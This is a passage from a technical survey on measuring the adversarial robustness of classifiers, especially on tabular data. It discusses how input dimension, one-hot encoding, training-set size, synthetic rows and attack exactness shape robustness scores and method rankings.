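Shafahi and colleagues conclude that the data distribution affects robustness more than dimension does. They prove that replacing every pixel with a b × b block of copies leaves the best possible L2 robustness unchanged if the perturbation budget is also multiplied by b. They also found that classifiers for CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 input values, were far easier to fool than classifiers for handwritten digits enlarged to a similar size (3,136 pixels).

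### The same images at different resolutions

Enlarging an image by copying pixels adds no information, so it's a poor model of data that really has more features. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) instead shrank high-resolution images to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels per side. They used 4,500 photographs of vegetable seeds (VegSeed), 15,000 of food (Food-30), and 17,411 AI-generated images that the classifier had to match to the program that made them (ResynthDB).

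For each dataset and resolution, they trained four kinds of network with four approaches to defence: none, training on attacked images, JPEG compression and noise removal. They attacked each of the resulting 192 networks with PGD and recorded the mean squared change per input value needed to fool it on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. The table shows the results for the most robust network at the lowest and highest resolutions. The last two columns give the total L2 change, calculated by multiplying the mean squared change by the number of inputs and taking the square root.

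| Dataset | Mean squared change, 64 pixels | 400 pixels | Factor of decrease | Total L2 change, 64 pixels | 400 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 0.000667 | 0.0000432 | 15 | 2.9 | 4.6 |
| Food-30 | 0.000316 | 0.0000568 | 6 | 2.0 | 5.2 |
| ResynthDB | 0.0000711 | 0.0000031 | 23 | 0.9 | 1.2 |

Higher resolution made the networks much easier to fool when the change was measured per input value. But the total L2 change needed to fool them went up, so the high-resolution networks would look more robust at a fixed L2 budget. Some undefended networks got worse on both measures. On ResynthDB, for example, the total change needed to fool an ordinary MobileNet fell from 0.30 to 0.20.

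The decrease was also smaller than expected from the √d result. The number of inputs rose 39-fold, so the typical change per input should have fallen by a factor of √39, or about 6.2, but for the most robust networks it fell by a factor of only 2.4 to 4.8. Most of these networks had been trained on attacked images, and such training also weakened the effect in Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' experiments.

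Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also checked whether concentration of measure could explain the trend. They drew a box around each class and found that its volume shrank at least exponentially as resolution rose, which makes Shafahi and colleagues' bound uninformative. They also corrected a mistake in the published bound, and the formula above includes the correction. The volume estimates are rough because they required at least 30,000 images per class, most of which were altered copies of a few hundred originals.

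The paper doesn't establish the cause, which could be the combination of high-dimensional geometry and the data, or something about how neural networks work. The number of inputs to the network probably isn't the whole explanation. The networks built on CLIP, a widely used image encoder, resize every image to 224 × 224 pixels before classifying it, so their input size never changed. The mean squared change needed to fool an undefended CLIP network on VegSeed still fell tenfold between the lowest and highest resolutions.

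### Why tables may behave differently

All of this evidence comes from images. Neighbouring pixels are similar, so raising the resolution mostly adds detail to the same picture. A new column in a table may measure something unrelated to the others, and may separate the classes well or not at all. The image networks had 12,288 to 480,000 inputs, whereas the tables in this comparison have 3 to 57 columns.

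elShehaby and Matrawy (2026), in *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*, provide some evidence from a table. They trained neural networks to detect network intrusions using 12, 30, 50, 75, 100 or 123 features, and tested about 2,200 configurations. In several of them, the attack success rate fell between 12 and 30 features. It then rose steeply as they added more, although clean accuracy was above 99.5% throughout.

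This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of features, d, because the wider tables add mostly weak features. The authors ranked the features by how well each one separates the classes, and the top 12 account for about 95% of the total importance. Attack success rises, as expected from the earlier example with irrelevant columns, but adding equally informative columns might have had a different effect.

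### Trees, networks and nearest neighbours

The number of columns matters less for a small decision tree than for most other classifiers. A tree of depth k has at most 2ᵏ − 1 tests, each on one feature, so at depth 4 it can use at most 15 of spambase's 57 columns. An attacker gains nothing by changing the others, and adding columns that the tree doesn't test doesn't change its robust accuracy. Extra columns can even help, because the learner has a better chance of finding one that separates the classes too widely for the attacker to push examples across the threshold. Large ensembles lose some of this protection, because a hundred small trees can together use every column.

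A neural network usually gives every column some weight, and a nearest-neighbour classifier, which predicts the class of the closest training row, cannot ignore any column. Suppose a is the closest row of the correct class and b is the closest row of the wrong class. The boundary between them is flat, so choosing between them works like a linear classifier whose weights are the differences a − b. An irrelevant column with random values between 0 and 1 adds 1/3 on average to the sum of absolute weights. If the informative columns contribute 1, twelve irrelevant ones raise the sum to about 5, which shrinks the L∞ radius to about a fifth for the same gap in score.

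The number of features can therefore change which classifier is more robust. A tree can be less robust than a network on a table with 4 columns but more robust on one with 57 columns, most of them irrelevant. Averaging the results over both tables would hide this.

### One-hot encoding

Neural networks need numbers, so researchers often use one-hot encoding, which replaces a column of categories with one column per category. In each row, the column for that row's category is 1 and the others are 0. *Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* notes that this increases the number of features and complicates the measurement of distance. For example, a table with five numerical columns and one column of 40 categories goes from 6 columns to 45. For a linear classifier with equal weights and a weight vector of unit length, the largest change in score that an L∞ perturbation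 of ε = 0.1 can cause rises from 0.24 to 0.67, although the table contains the same information.

Much of that shift comes from impossible rows. At ε = 0.1, the attacker can lower the current category to 0.9 and raise the other 39 to 0.1 each, but no real record belongs partly to 40 categories. *CaFA* (2025), an attack designed for tables, requires exactly one of the columns to be 1. With that rule, switching category is a change of 1 in L∞ and √2 in L2, so no attack with a budget below 1 can switch it.

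The choice of rule affects some methods more than others. A tree that splits a one-hot column at 0.5 ignores changes of 0.1, but a network may respond to such changes in all 40 columns. Without the rule, the network can look less robust than the tree because of records that can't exist. The choice of attack also matters. *TabAttackBench* (2025) finds that most of the attacks it covers mainly change numerical columns and largely ignore categorical ones, with PGD as the exception. For those attacks, the number of numerical columns is a better guide than d to how many features they change.

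### Attackers who control only some columns

Many attackers can change only some columns. For a linear classifier under L∞, the shift is then ε times the sum of the absolute weights on the columns they control. This is why the radius in the fraud example rose from 0.05 to 0.075 when the attacker couldn't change the account's age.

If the attacker controls m columns chosen at random out of d, those columns have m/d of the total absolute weight on average. Having fewer columns is then equivalent to having a smaller budget:

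$$L_\infty:\ \ \varepsilon\,\frac{m}{d} \qquad\qquad L_2:\ \ \varepsilon\sqrt{\frac{m}{d}}.$$

An attacker who controls 5 of 50 columns with a budget of ε = 0.1 is equivalent to one who controls all 50 with a budget of 0.01 under L∞ or about 0.03 under L2.

*How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues, 2023) tested this on image networks by letting PGD change only a random selection of input values. On 10,000 ImageNet photographs, the attack success rate dropped substantially only when PGD could change less than about 10% of the values. When success was plotted against the equivalent budget, the curves for different values of m almost coincided. The same was true for handwritten digits and CIFAR-10.

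The formula is less reliable for small tables. It describes an average over random choices among thousands of pixels, but a real attacker controls particular columns, such as the amount of a payment. If the attacker controls two columns in a table of 8, those two might have most of the weight or almost none. Changes to a column affect a tree only if the tree tests that column. Researchers should therefore report which columns the attacker can change as well as how many, because two tables with the same d can give the attacker very different amounts of control.

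### Intrinsic dimension

A table's rows may vary in far fewer directions than it has columns. The intrinsic dimension counts those directions. Amsaleg, Bailey and colleagues (2016), in *The Vulnerability of Learning to Adversarial Perturbation Increases with Intrinsic Dimensionality*, use a local version, which measures how quickly the number of neighbours grows as one moves away from a row. If F(r) is the share of rows within distance r, the local intrinsic dimension is

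$$\mathrm{ID}(r) = \frac{r\,F'(r)}{F(r)}.$$

When rows fill m dimensions evenly, F(r) is proportional to rᵐ and the formula gives a dimension of m. For example, if the rows lie evenly on a flat sheet, doubling the distance includes four times as many rows, so the dimension is 2 even if the table has 50 columns.

Amsaleg and colleagues study an attack that moves a row straight towards its k-th nearest neighbour until that neighbour becomes the closest. As the number of rows grows, the share of the distance the attacker must cover approaches a limit of at most 1 − (2k)^(−2/m), where m is the intrinsic dimension. For the tenth neighbour, this bound is 45% when the intrinsic dimension is 10 and 11% when it is 50. The share also fell as intrinsic dimension rose in tests on up to a billion simulated rows and on features from image networks. The CIFAR-10 features had 9,408 columns, but their estimated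 intrinsic dimension was below 100.

The theorem is of limited use for small tables. It covers only attacks that go less than halfway. For the tenth neighbour, this requires an intrinsic dimension of at least 9, which is more than the number of columns in haberman, blood-transfusion or diabetes. The theorem also describes the limit as the number of rows grows to infinity, and it applies to nearest-neighbour classifiers under L2.

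The gap between d and the intrinsic dimension can itself affect robustness. In *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, Haldar, Xing and Song (2024) prove that in two-layer networks this gap doesn't affect performance on ordinary data but makes the network more vulnerable to changes that move a row outside the region where real rows lie.

The two identical columns in blood-transfusion show how this can happen. A linear classifier that gives them weights of 3 and −2 scores every real donor the same as one with weights of 1 and 0, so the two have the same clean accuracy. But an L∞ attacker can shift the first classifier's score by 5ε and the second's by only ε. Tanay and Griffin call this boundary tilting and found that penalising large weights during training prevents the worst cases. Here, such a penalty would favour weights of 0.5 and 0.5, which also limit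 the shift to ε.

Researchers can estimate the intrinsic dimension from the distances between each row and its nearest neighbours, but the estimate is rough on small tables. With 20 neighbours, the standard error of the estimate for a single row is about 22% of the true value. The usual estimator also takes the logarithm of each distance, so it fails when the distance is zero. This happens in tables like haberman, where every value is a whole number and some patients have identical records.

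## How the number of training rows changes robustness

Classifiers can need far more training rows to achieve robust accuracy than clean accuracy. Some methods need more extra rows than others, so which method performs best can depend on the size of the table.

### Why robust accuracy takes longer to learn

In the previous section's example, a linear classifier had four informative columns and 53 irrelevant ones, and imperfect training left each irrelevant column with a small weight. The number of training rows determines how small those weights are.

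Suppose a learner has n rows, half from each class, and sets each column's weight to half the difference between that column's two class averages. Values within each class have a standard deviation of 0.2, so each weight has a standard error of 0.2/√n. With 100 rows, the irrelevant columns get weights of around 0.02, compared with 0.15 for the informative ones.

Under an L∞ attack, the damage from the 53 irrelevant columns is proportional to the sum of their absolute weights. With n training rows, that sum is about 8.5/√n, so halving the damage takes four times as many rows.

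| Training rows | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 85.5% | 5.1% |
| 100 | 91.0% | 20.8% |
| 400 | 92.7% | 42.1% |
| 1,600 | 93.2% | 55.8% |
| 10,000 | 93.3% | 64.0% |
| Unlimited | 93.3% | 69.1% |

After 400 rows, clean accuracy is within a point of its limit, but a constant prediction (50%) would still do better under attack.

A learner that trains against the attack needs far fewer rows here. It keeps a column only if half the difference between the class averages exceeds ε, because otherwise the attacker can shift the column's values enough to cancel that difference. With 100 rows, an irrelevant column would be kept only if its estimated weight were off by five standard errors. The learner therefore drops all 53 irrelevant columns and reaches a robust accuracy of about 69%.

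### The Gaussian model

In some cases, no training method can avoid needing extra training rows for robustness. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proves this for a simple data model with two equally common classes and d columns. The class averages are θ and −θ, and every column has independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ. The length of θ is about √d, so a typical column's class averages are about 2 apart. σ may grow with d, up to a constant times d^(1/4).

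Under these assumptions, a single training row is enough for 99% clean accuracy. The learner uses the row as the weights, with the signs reversed if the row belongs to the second class. Each weight is mostly noise, but the noise averages out over many columns.

Robust accuracy needs more rows if the L∞ budget is a fixed size. For budgets up to 1/4 that are not too close to zero, the number of rows needed satisfies

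$$\frac{c}{\log d} \;\le\; \frac{n}{\varepsilon^2\sqrt d} \;\le\; c',$$

where c and c′ are constants. The number therefore grows roughly as √d, while clean accuracy still needs only one row.

For example, take 10,000 columns with class averages of 1 and −1 and a noise variance of 40. One training row gives a clean accuracy of about 99% but a robust accuracy of 25% at ε = 0.25. Averaging four rows raises robust accuracy to about 95%.

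The lower limit applies to every learning algorithm, including nonlinear ones. To prove it, Schmidt and colleagues draw θ at random and consider the best possible estimate of θ from the training rows. The attacker subtracts this estimate from every row of the first class and adds it to every row of the second. Given the training data, the two classes then have the same distribution, so no classifier can have an expected accuracy above 50%. The attack fits within the budget as long as no entry of the estimate exceeds ε. With few rows, the estimate is close to zero and the attack is possible. As rows are added, the estimate moves towards the true θ, until some entries exceed ε.

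The √d comes from the model's assumption that the noise variance σ² grows as √d. With noisy weights, the averaging method needs a number of rows proportional to ε²σ². If the noise in each column stayed the same, extra columns would not increase the number of rows needed. A wide table therefore needs many rows for robustness when each column is weak on its own, which is often true of tasks that depend on small contributions from many measurements.

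The constants are also unknown, so we can't use the theorem to calculate how many rows a particular table needs. A difference in noise between two small tables could easily outweigh the factor √d.

### Yes-or-no columns

When features are binary, a classifier may not need more rows to be robust than to be accurate. In a second model, each column is 1 or −1, with one value slightly more likely than the other within each class. Linear classifiers again need many more rows to be robust than to be accurate. But a classifier that first rounds every value to 1 or −1 undoes any change smaller than 1, so one training row is enough for both accuracy and robustness.

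A decision tree that splits binary columns at the midpoint between their two values does this rounding automatically, so on a table of yes-or-no answers it may need no extra rows for robustness, even where a linear classifier needs many. Schmidt and colleagues found that adding a rounding layer to a neural network greatly reduced the number of training images it needed for robustness on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits whose pixels are mostly black or white. The layer made no significant difference on CIFAR-10, a set of colour photographs.

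### Experiments with image data

The same paper also trained networks against PGD attacks on subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN (more than 600,000 images of house numbers). Reaching a given robust accuracy took far more images than reaching the same clean accuracy. On SVHN, clean accuracy levelled off well before robust accuracy did as the number of images grew. On CIFAR-10, one network classified almost all its training images correctly even under attack, but on test images its robust accuracy was only 47% and its clean accuracy about 87%.

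Some of the extra rows don't need labels. Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, split a classifier's expected error under attack into how often it is wrong on unaltered data and how often an attack changes its prediction. Measuring the second part doesn't require labels. In their experiments, unlabelled images improved robustness on MNIST and CIFAR-10. A hospital with 300 diagnosed patients and thousands of undiagnosed ones might benefit in the same way, though this evidence comes only from images.

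In *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically*, Sun, Zhu and Lin (2019) trained networks in the ordinary way, without attacked examples, on growing subsets of MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10. Once they had used all the real images, they added artificial ones from a generative model. They measured the share of correctly classified images that stayed correct under attack. As the data grew, this share first fell and then rose to nearly 100%. The turning point came earliest on MNIST and latest on CIFAR-10, the hardest of the three to classify.

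Sun and colleagues describe the first phase as a trade-off between accuracy and robustness, but their measure, the share of correctly classified rows that stay correct under attack, can fall while robust accuracy rises. Suppose a classifier gets 80 of 100 rows right and 60 of those stay correct under attack, a share of 75%. With more training data, it gets 90 right and 63 stay correct. The share falls to 70%, but robust accuracy rises from 60% to 63%. The newly correct rows are likely to be close to the decision boundary and therefore easy to attack.

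The later rise in robustness is also uncertain. The networks' predictions became so confident that the slopes of the loss, which most of the study's attacks follow, almost vanished. Sun and colleagues argue that the networks had become truly robust, but the attacks may also have become weaker.

### When more data widens the gap

More training data can also make a robustly trained model fall further behind an ordinary one on clean data. *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap Between Adversarially Robust and Standard Models* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2020) compares two linear learners on data like that in the Gaussian model, with a fixed limit on the size of each weight. The ordinary learner gives every column the largest weight allowed. The robust learner does the same for columns that pass the test against ε and gives the others zero weight.

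Let μ be half the distance between a column's class averages. The result depends on how μ compares with the budget:

- **If ε is larger than μ in every column,** the gap widens with every added row and approaches a positive limit.
- **If ε is smaller than μ in every informative column,** the gap widens at first and later shrinks to zero.

When all columns have the same μ and σ, the second case guarantees that the gap widens while

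$$n < \max\left\{\tfrac{3}{2},\; 2\log\frac{1}{1-\varepsilon/\mu}\right\}\left(\frac{\sigma}{\mu}\right)^2.$$

With μ = 0.15, σ = 0.2 and ε = 0.1, this covers only the first three rows. With a much weaker signal (μ = 0.01) and ε = 0.009, it covers about 1,800 rows, more than most small tables have.

The gap is measured in a clean test loss that rewards high scores for the true class, so the theorem has no direct implications for robust accuracy. The gap can widen just because the ordinary learner gets better at using weak columns that the robust learner rightly ignores. For example, suppose a table has four columns with μ = 0.15 and 53 with μ = 0.05. With unlimited rows, equal weights on all 57 columns give a clean accuracy of 98.4% but a robust accuracy of only 5.2% at ε = 0.1. Using only the four strong columns gives a clean accuracy of 93.3% and a robust accuracy of 69.1%.

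A follow-up, *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020), examines the robust model's performance on clean data instead of the gap. It finds that more data can help, hurt, or help at first, then hurt, then help again. Clean accuracy alone could therefore mislead researchers about how extra rows affect a robust method.

### Learning curves that cross

A learning curve shows how a method's score changes with the number of training rows. If two methods improve at different rates, their curves can cross, in which case the better method depends on the number of rows.

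For example, the ordinary linear learner on the 57-column table at the start of this section can be compared with a tree that makes a single split, halfway between the class averages of one informative column. The tree has a clean accuracy of 77.3% and a robust accuracy of 59.9% at ε = 0.1. It is likely to find a suitable column within 100 rows, and more data then hardly helps it. The linear learner is well ahead of the tree in clean accuracy by 25 rows, but overtakes it in robust accuracy only at about 3,200 rows.

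In tests on tables of a few hundred rows, the tree appears more robust than the linear classifier, but with 10,000 rows the linear classifier appears more robust. Clean accuracy does not indicate this reversal, because the linear classifier has the higher clean accuracy at both sizes.

Something similar may happen with tabular foundation models, which are large neural networks trained in advance on synthetic tables. To classify a new row, they take it as input together with labelled training rows, called the context, without any change to their weights. In *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025) attacked two of these models, TabPFNv2 and TabICL, when their contexts had 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000 rows. The three datasets covered phishing links (URL), intensive-care patients (WIDS) and loans (LCLD).

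The number of training rows in the context usually made little difference to robustness. On LCLD, however, TabPFNv2's robust accuracy fell sharply as the context grew, while TabICL's barely changed. With the study's standard settings, TabPFNv2's robust accuracy was 9.0% and TabICL's was 10.2%, so TabPFNv2 was probably more robust than TabICL with the smallest context.

The drop is hard to interpret because the study measures robust accuracy only on the class that the attacker wants to disguise. A model that predicted this class for every row would score 100%. A different context could therefore lower TabPFNv2's score by making it predict the class less often, even if the model were no easier to attack.

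### Row limits

Tabular foundation models can also be at a disadvantage because they can't use all the data. In Djilani and colleagues' experiments, neither model could handle more than 10,000 context rows, although TabICL can in theory take 500,000. LCLD has about 915,000 training rows, so the foundation models used roughly 1% of them. To avoid relying on an unlucky sample, the researchers drew ten random samples, with and without balancing the classes, and kept the one that worked best on clean validation data. The other models, which came from an existing benchmark, did not have this row limit.

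| Model | URL | WIDS | LCLD |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2 | 25.2% | 30.8% | 9.0% |
| TabICL | 20.2% | 30.5% | 10.2% |
| XGBoost | 16.3% | 35.7% | 10.3% |
| Random forest | 48.3% | 11.0% | 27.5% |
| STG (a neural network) | 56.9% | 63.6% | 52.6% |

These are robust accuracies under the study's strongest attack. On URL, where the whole training set fit into the context, both foundation models beat XGBoost. On the two larger tables, where only a sample fit, XGBoost matched or beat them. The row limit could explain this, but the three datasets differ in many other ways. Training XGBoost on the same 10,000 rows would help show whether the limit is responsible. The limit can't fully explain why the foundation models are weak, since STG beat them by more than 30 points on URL too.

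What the context rows contain can matter more than how many there are. Djilani and colleagues repeatedly replaced context rows with attacked versions that kept their true labels. This raised TabPFNv2's robust accuracy on LCLD from 9.0% to 41.2%, with no loss of accuracy on unaltered rows of the same class.

### Time limits

A slow method may not finish on a larger table, and how researchers score unfinished runs affects the comparison. In 2022 experiments, Vos and Verwer gave each method 30 minutes per run on one processor core. Some solver-based methods could stop at any time and return the best tree found so far. GROOT, TREANT and one solver-based method could not, so if they ran out of time, Vos and Verwer substituted a constant prediction. They attribute TREANT's lower-than-expected scores to time-outs.

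How much a time-out lowers a method's score depends on the dataset. On diabetes, where GROOT did no better than a constant prediction, a time-out would barely lower it. On ionosphere at ε = 0.20, GROOT beat a constant prediction by about 20 points, so a single time-out could lower a method's average over the 24 combinations of dataset and budget by almost a point. The best and worst averages in the study differ by only 4.3 points.

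TREANT is more likely to run out of time on large tables. For a tree of depth k, Vos and Verwer give these growth rates in their 2020 paper:

$$\text{GROOT: } n\log n \cdot 2^k d \qquad\qquad \text{TREANT: } n^2 \cdot 2^k\, 2^r d,$$

where r is the number of rules that describe what the attacker may do. GROOT is faster because it has a formula for the worst an attacker can do to a possible split. TREANT works out all possible attacks in advance and runs a numerical solver for each split.

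Going from 306 rows (haberman) to 6,497 (wine, the largest table in the 2022 study) multiplies n log n by about 33 and n² by about 450. If both methods took one minute on haberman and only n changed, GROOT would need 33 minutes on wine and TREANT seven and a half hours. In practice GROOT starts with a large advantage, and at depth 4 it was about 100 times faster on average over fourteen datasets. Extra columns also slow TREANT more, because each column the attacker can change needs its own rules.

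The time limit matters even for methods that can stop early. For trees of depth 3, one solver-based method, LSU-MaxSAT, found good trees fastest. Two others that started from a GROOT tree caught up after about 10 and 100 seconds, and two that started from scratch caught up after about 1,000 seconds. With a one-minute limit, LSU-MaxSAT would have looked clearly better than the methods that started from scratch, but after 30 minutes the difference had almost disappeared.

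### Synthetic training rows

If real rows are scarce, researchers can generate synthetic ones. *Tabular Bench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) tests this approach with more than 200 neural networks on five real uses of tabular data. The networks cover five designs, with ordinary or adversarial training (training on attacked rows), and with or without synthetic data. The attack must respect rules such as a web address being at least as long as the host name inside it. Robust accuracy again counts only the class the attacker wants to disguise.

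The table gives the robust accuracy of one design, TabTransformer, before any synthetic data is added.

| Dataset | Rows | Features | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTU (botnet traffic) | 198,128 | 756 | 95.3% | 95.3% |
| LCLD (loans) | 1,220,092 | 28 | 7.9% | 70.3% |
| Malware | 17,584 | 24,222 | 94.0% | 95.0% |
| URL (phishing links) | 11,430 | 63 | 8.9% | 56.7% |
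| WIDS (intensive care) | 91,713 | 186 | 45.9% | 65.1% |

Robustness doesn't follow the number of rows here. With ordinary training, LCLD has by far the most rows and the lowest score.

Simonetto and colleagues made synthetic rows with six methods. Five are generative models that learn the distribution of the training data, and each produced 100 times as many rows as the original table. The sixth, Cutmix, combines random halves of the features from two real rows of the same class. Each training batch was half real and half synthetic.

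With adversarial training, the best version with synthetic data beat the version without it in 16 of 20 combinations of model design and dataset. This count excludes the malware dataset because its models were already robust. On the URL dataset, the most robust TabNet model trained with synthetic data kept a robust accuracy above 40% at ten times the usual attack budget, while the accuracy of the most robust TabNet model trained without it fell to zero.

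The count of 16 out of 20 is weaker evidence than it looks, because it compares the best of up to six synthetic data options with the one version without synthetic data. If all seven were equally good, the version without synthetic data would come first in about three of 20 cases, and it came first in four. Cutmix came first in seven, so it may have a real advantage.

Some high scores also come from models of little use. Without synthetic data, adversarially trained TabNet has a robust accuracy of 91.8% on URL, but it flags about 59% of legitimate links as phishing. On CTU, TabTransformer with data from the generator CTGAN detects every botnet connection before any adversarial attack, but its accuracy over both classes is 4.4% because it also flags nearly all normal traffic.

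Even the smallest table in TabularBench has 37 times as many rows as haberman. Synthetic data may help less on a table of 300 rows, because the generator has to learn from the same few rows as the classifier.

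## When the attack is stronger against one method or dataset than another

A robustness score depends on the skill of the attack as well as on the classifier. An attack that isn't exact misses some adversarial examples, and every miss counts in the classifier's favour. Suppose a classifier has clean accuracy a and true robust accuracy p, so an attack could succeed on a share a − p of the test rows. If the attack succeeds on only a fraction q of those rows,

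$$\text{measured robust accuracy} = a - q(a-p) = p + (1-q)(a-p).$$

If two classifiers both have a clean accuracy of 90% and a true robust accuracy of 60%, but q is 0.95 for one and 0.60 for the other, their measured robust accuracies are 61.5% and 72%. This gap of 10.5 points comes entirely from the attack. Larger test sets and paired tests don't correct it, because they address only chance variation. With enough rows, McNemar's test would find this false gap significant.

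### Where exact attacks are possible

An exact attack has q = 1. Exact attacks are practical for single decision trees and for nearest-neighbour classifiers that use only the closest training row (1-NN). In 1-NN, each training row has a cell that contains all the points closer to that row than to any other training row. The robustness radius of a test row is its distance to the nearest cell that belongs to another class.

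*Evaluating the Robustness of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers* (2019) shows that moving the test row straight towards a training row of the wrong class can miss the smallest change that alters the prediction. Suppose the correct class has a training row at (0, 0), the wrong class has one at (1, 0), and the test row is at (0.3, 0.8). The prediction changes once the first feature passes 0.5, so raising that feature by 0.2 is enough. Moving straight towards the wrong-class row takes an L2 change of 0.30, about 1.5 times as large.

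Yang and colleagues, who also proposed adversarial pruning, extended the exact method to other classifiers with their region-based attack:

1. Divide the feature space into flat-sided regions in which the classifier's prediction is constant.
2. In each region with a different prediction, find the point closest to the test row.
3. Keep the closest of these points. Its distance is the robustness radius.

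Under L∞, the second step is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly. For a test row x and a region P, it is

$$\min_{z,\,t}\ t \quad\text{subject to}\quad z \in P,\quad -t \le z_j - x_j \le t \ \text{ for every feature } j.$$

The difficulty is the number of regions.

| Classifier | Regions, at most | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One tree with L leaves | L | 32 at depth 5 |
| 1-NN on n training rows | n | 490 for 490 rows |
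| k-NN on n training rows | $\binom{n}{k}$ | 19 million for k = 3 and 490 rows, 1.3 billion for 2,000 rows |
| T trees with L leaves each | Lᵀ | about 10¹⁵ for ten trees of depth 5 |

For tree ensembles, integer programming avoids listing every region. The solver chooses one leaf from each tree so that the choices are compatible, the combined prediction changes, and the distance is as small as possible. It can rule out many combinations at once, which makes small ensembles manageable. But the problem is NP-hard, so the solving time can grow exponentially with the number of trees.

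The number of rows matters for trees too, because a tree without a depth limit usually grows more leaves on a larger table. *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* adds that verification time also depends on where the training method places its splits, so an exact attack might finish for one method but not for another on the same table. As with the 30-minute training limit, the missing results would come mainly from large tables and large models.

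In their experiments, Yang and colleagues chose between an exact and an approximate attack based more on the type of classifier than on the size of the table. They used the exact attack for 1-NN and single trees on all nine datasets, and the approximate one for 3-NN and random forests, even on a table with 483 training rows. The approximate attack searches only the regions around the nearest training rows of another class, 50 of them for 3-NN and 100 for forests. Table size determined the choice only when they generated attacked rows for adversarial training.

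For 1-NN, they ran both the exact and approximate versions. The average distances agreed to three decimals on five datasets with up to 2,000 training rows, but the approximate distances were about 3% to 4% too large on the three datasets with at least 12,000.

### The same attack can miss more against one method

Older attacks missed far more. The table gives 2020 results as the average L∞ change each attack needed to alter a prediction, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack. The direct attack moves a row towards nearby training rows of another class, and the black-box attack uses only the classifier's predictions.

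| Dataset | Training rows | Features | 1-NN, direct | 1-NN, black-box | 1-NN, exact | Tree, black-box | Tree, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian credit | 490 | 14 | 0.442 | 0.336 | 0.151 | 0.139 | 0.070 |
| cancer | 483 | 10 | 0.223 | 0.364 | 0.137 | 0.334 | 0.255 |
| diabetes | 568 | 8 | 0.074 | 0.112 | 0.035 | 0.133 | 0.085 |
| covtype | 2,000 | 54 | 0.130 | 0.199 | 0.066 | 0.083 | 0.051 |
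| fourclass | 662 | 2 | 0.109 | 0.124 | 0.090 | 0.197 | 0.137 |
| halfmoon | 2,000 | 2 | 0.070 | 0.129 | 0.058 | 0.148 | 0.085 |
| f-mnist06 | 12,000 | 25 | 0.080 | 0.140 | 0.029 | 0.134 | 0.079 |
| f-mnist35 | 12,000 | 25 | 0.187 | 0.244 | 0.075 | 0.185 | 0.115 |
| mnist17 | 13,007 | 25 | 0.161 | 0.251 | 0.070 | 0.171 | 0.123 |

On the Australian credit data, the direct attack made 1-NN look almost three times as robust as it was. The attack's distances were about 21% too large on the two datasets with only two features, and between 63% and 193% too large on the other seven. Under the direct attack, 1-NN looks more robust on covtype than on fourclass, but the exact distances show that it is less robust on covtype.

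The comparison was unfair even though both methods faced the same black-box attack, because the attack overestimated the distance by a factor of 2.9 on average for 1-NN and 1.6 for the tree. On cancer, f-mnist06, f-mnist35 and mnist17, 1-NN looked more robust than the tree under this attack, but the tree was more robust under the exact attack. The test rows differ somewhat between the two methods, because each average covers 100 rows that the classifier in question got right.

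The direct attack is no longer needed for 1-NN, but evaluations of large forests still depend on approximate attacks. Yang and colleagues found that their approximate attack was stronger than the black-box attack against forests on five datasets and weaker on the other four. On the Australian dataset, the stronger attack found an average distance of 0.364 for the forest, compared with an exact average of 0.070 for the tree. The forest may well be more robust, but 0.364 is only an upper limit on its true average.

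Hybrid classifiers that apply nearest neighbours to the internal features of a neural network have a similar problem. *Minimum-Norm Adversarial Examples on KNN and KNN-Based Models* (2020) points out that the exact method doesn't work on them.

### First under one setting, last under another

Changing one setting of an attack can also reverse a ranking. In *A Theory of the Mechanics of Information*, Hazard, Resnick and colleagues (2026) compared six classifiers on 27 datasets, most of them small. They work for Howso, whose software predicts from similar past rows, and were testing their own product. They used the region-based attack and limited the changes to a region defined by the K most similar training rows.

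| Model | Clean accuracy | Under attack, K = 3 | Under attack, K = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Howso | 81.9% | 59.6% | 73.7% |
| Logistic regression | 79.5% | 68.4% | 74.2% |
| Decision tree | 78.3% | 56.4% | 64.1% |
| k-NN | 79.6% | 43.6% | 75.7% |
| LightGBM | 83.5% | 61.9% | 71.7% |
| XGBoost | 83.4% | 63.3% | 69.1% |

k-NN comes last by almost 13 points with K = 3 but first with K = 1. Howso comes fourth with K = 3 and third with K = 1, so the rankings don't suggest that the authors favoured their product.

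The paper labels K = 1 "exact" and K = 3 "approx", but these labels can't have their usual meaning. An exact attack would produce lower scores than an approximate one if both allowed the same changes, but K = 1 produced higher scores for every model. K = 1 must therefore allow fewer changes, which fits Hazard and colleagues' description of it as the tighter constraint. If an attacker can make the changes allowed under K = 3, 75.7% greatly overstates k-NN's robustness.

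The effect of the setting also depends on the dataset. On a set of handwritten digits, Howso scores 92.8% with K = 1 and 47.5% with K = 3. On haberman, it scores 67.7% and 62.9%, a difference of three rows. With K = 1, the haberman score is one row higher than Howso's clean accuracy. True robust accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy, because an attacker can always leave a row unchanged. The attack must have corrected at least one wrong prediction, which the study counted as a success for the classifier. One row matters because the test sets have only 12 to 360 rows.

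### Invalid rows and denominators

An attack on tabular data can produce an impossible record, such as a borrower with more open accounts than total accounts. Researchers handle these records differently, and how they do so can change the measured robustness more than the choice of classifier does.

Suppose an attack runs on 100 rows that a classifier gets right. It changes the prediction on 60 of them, but 45 of those 60 changed rows are invalid. Of the 40 failed attempts, 10 also produce invalid rows.

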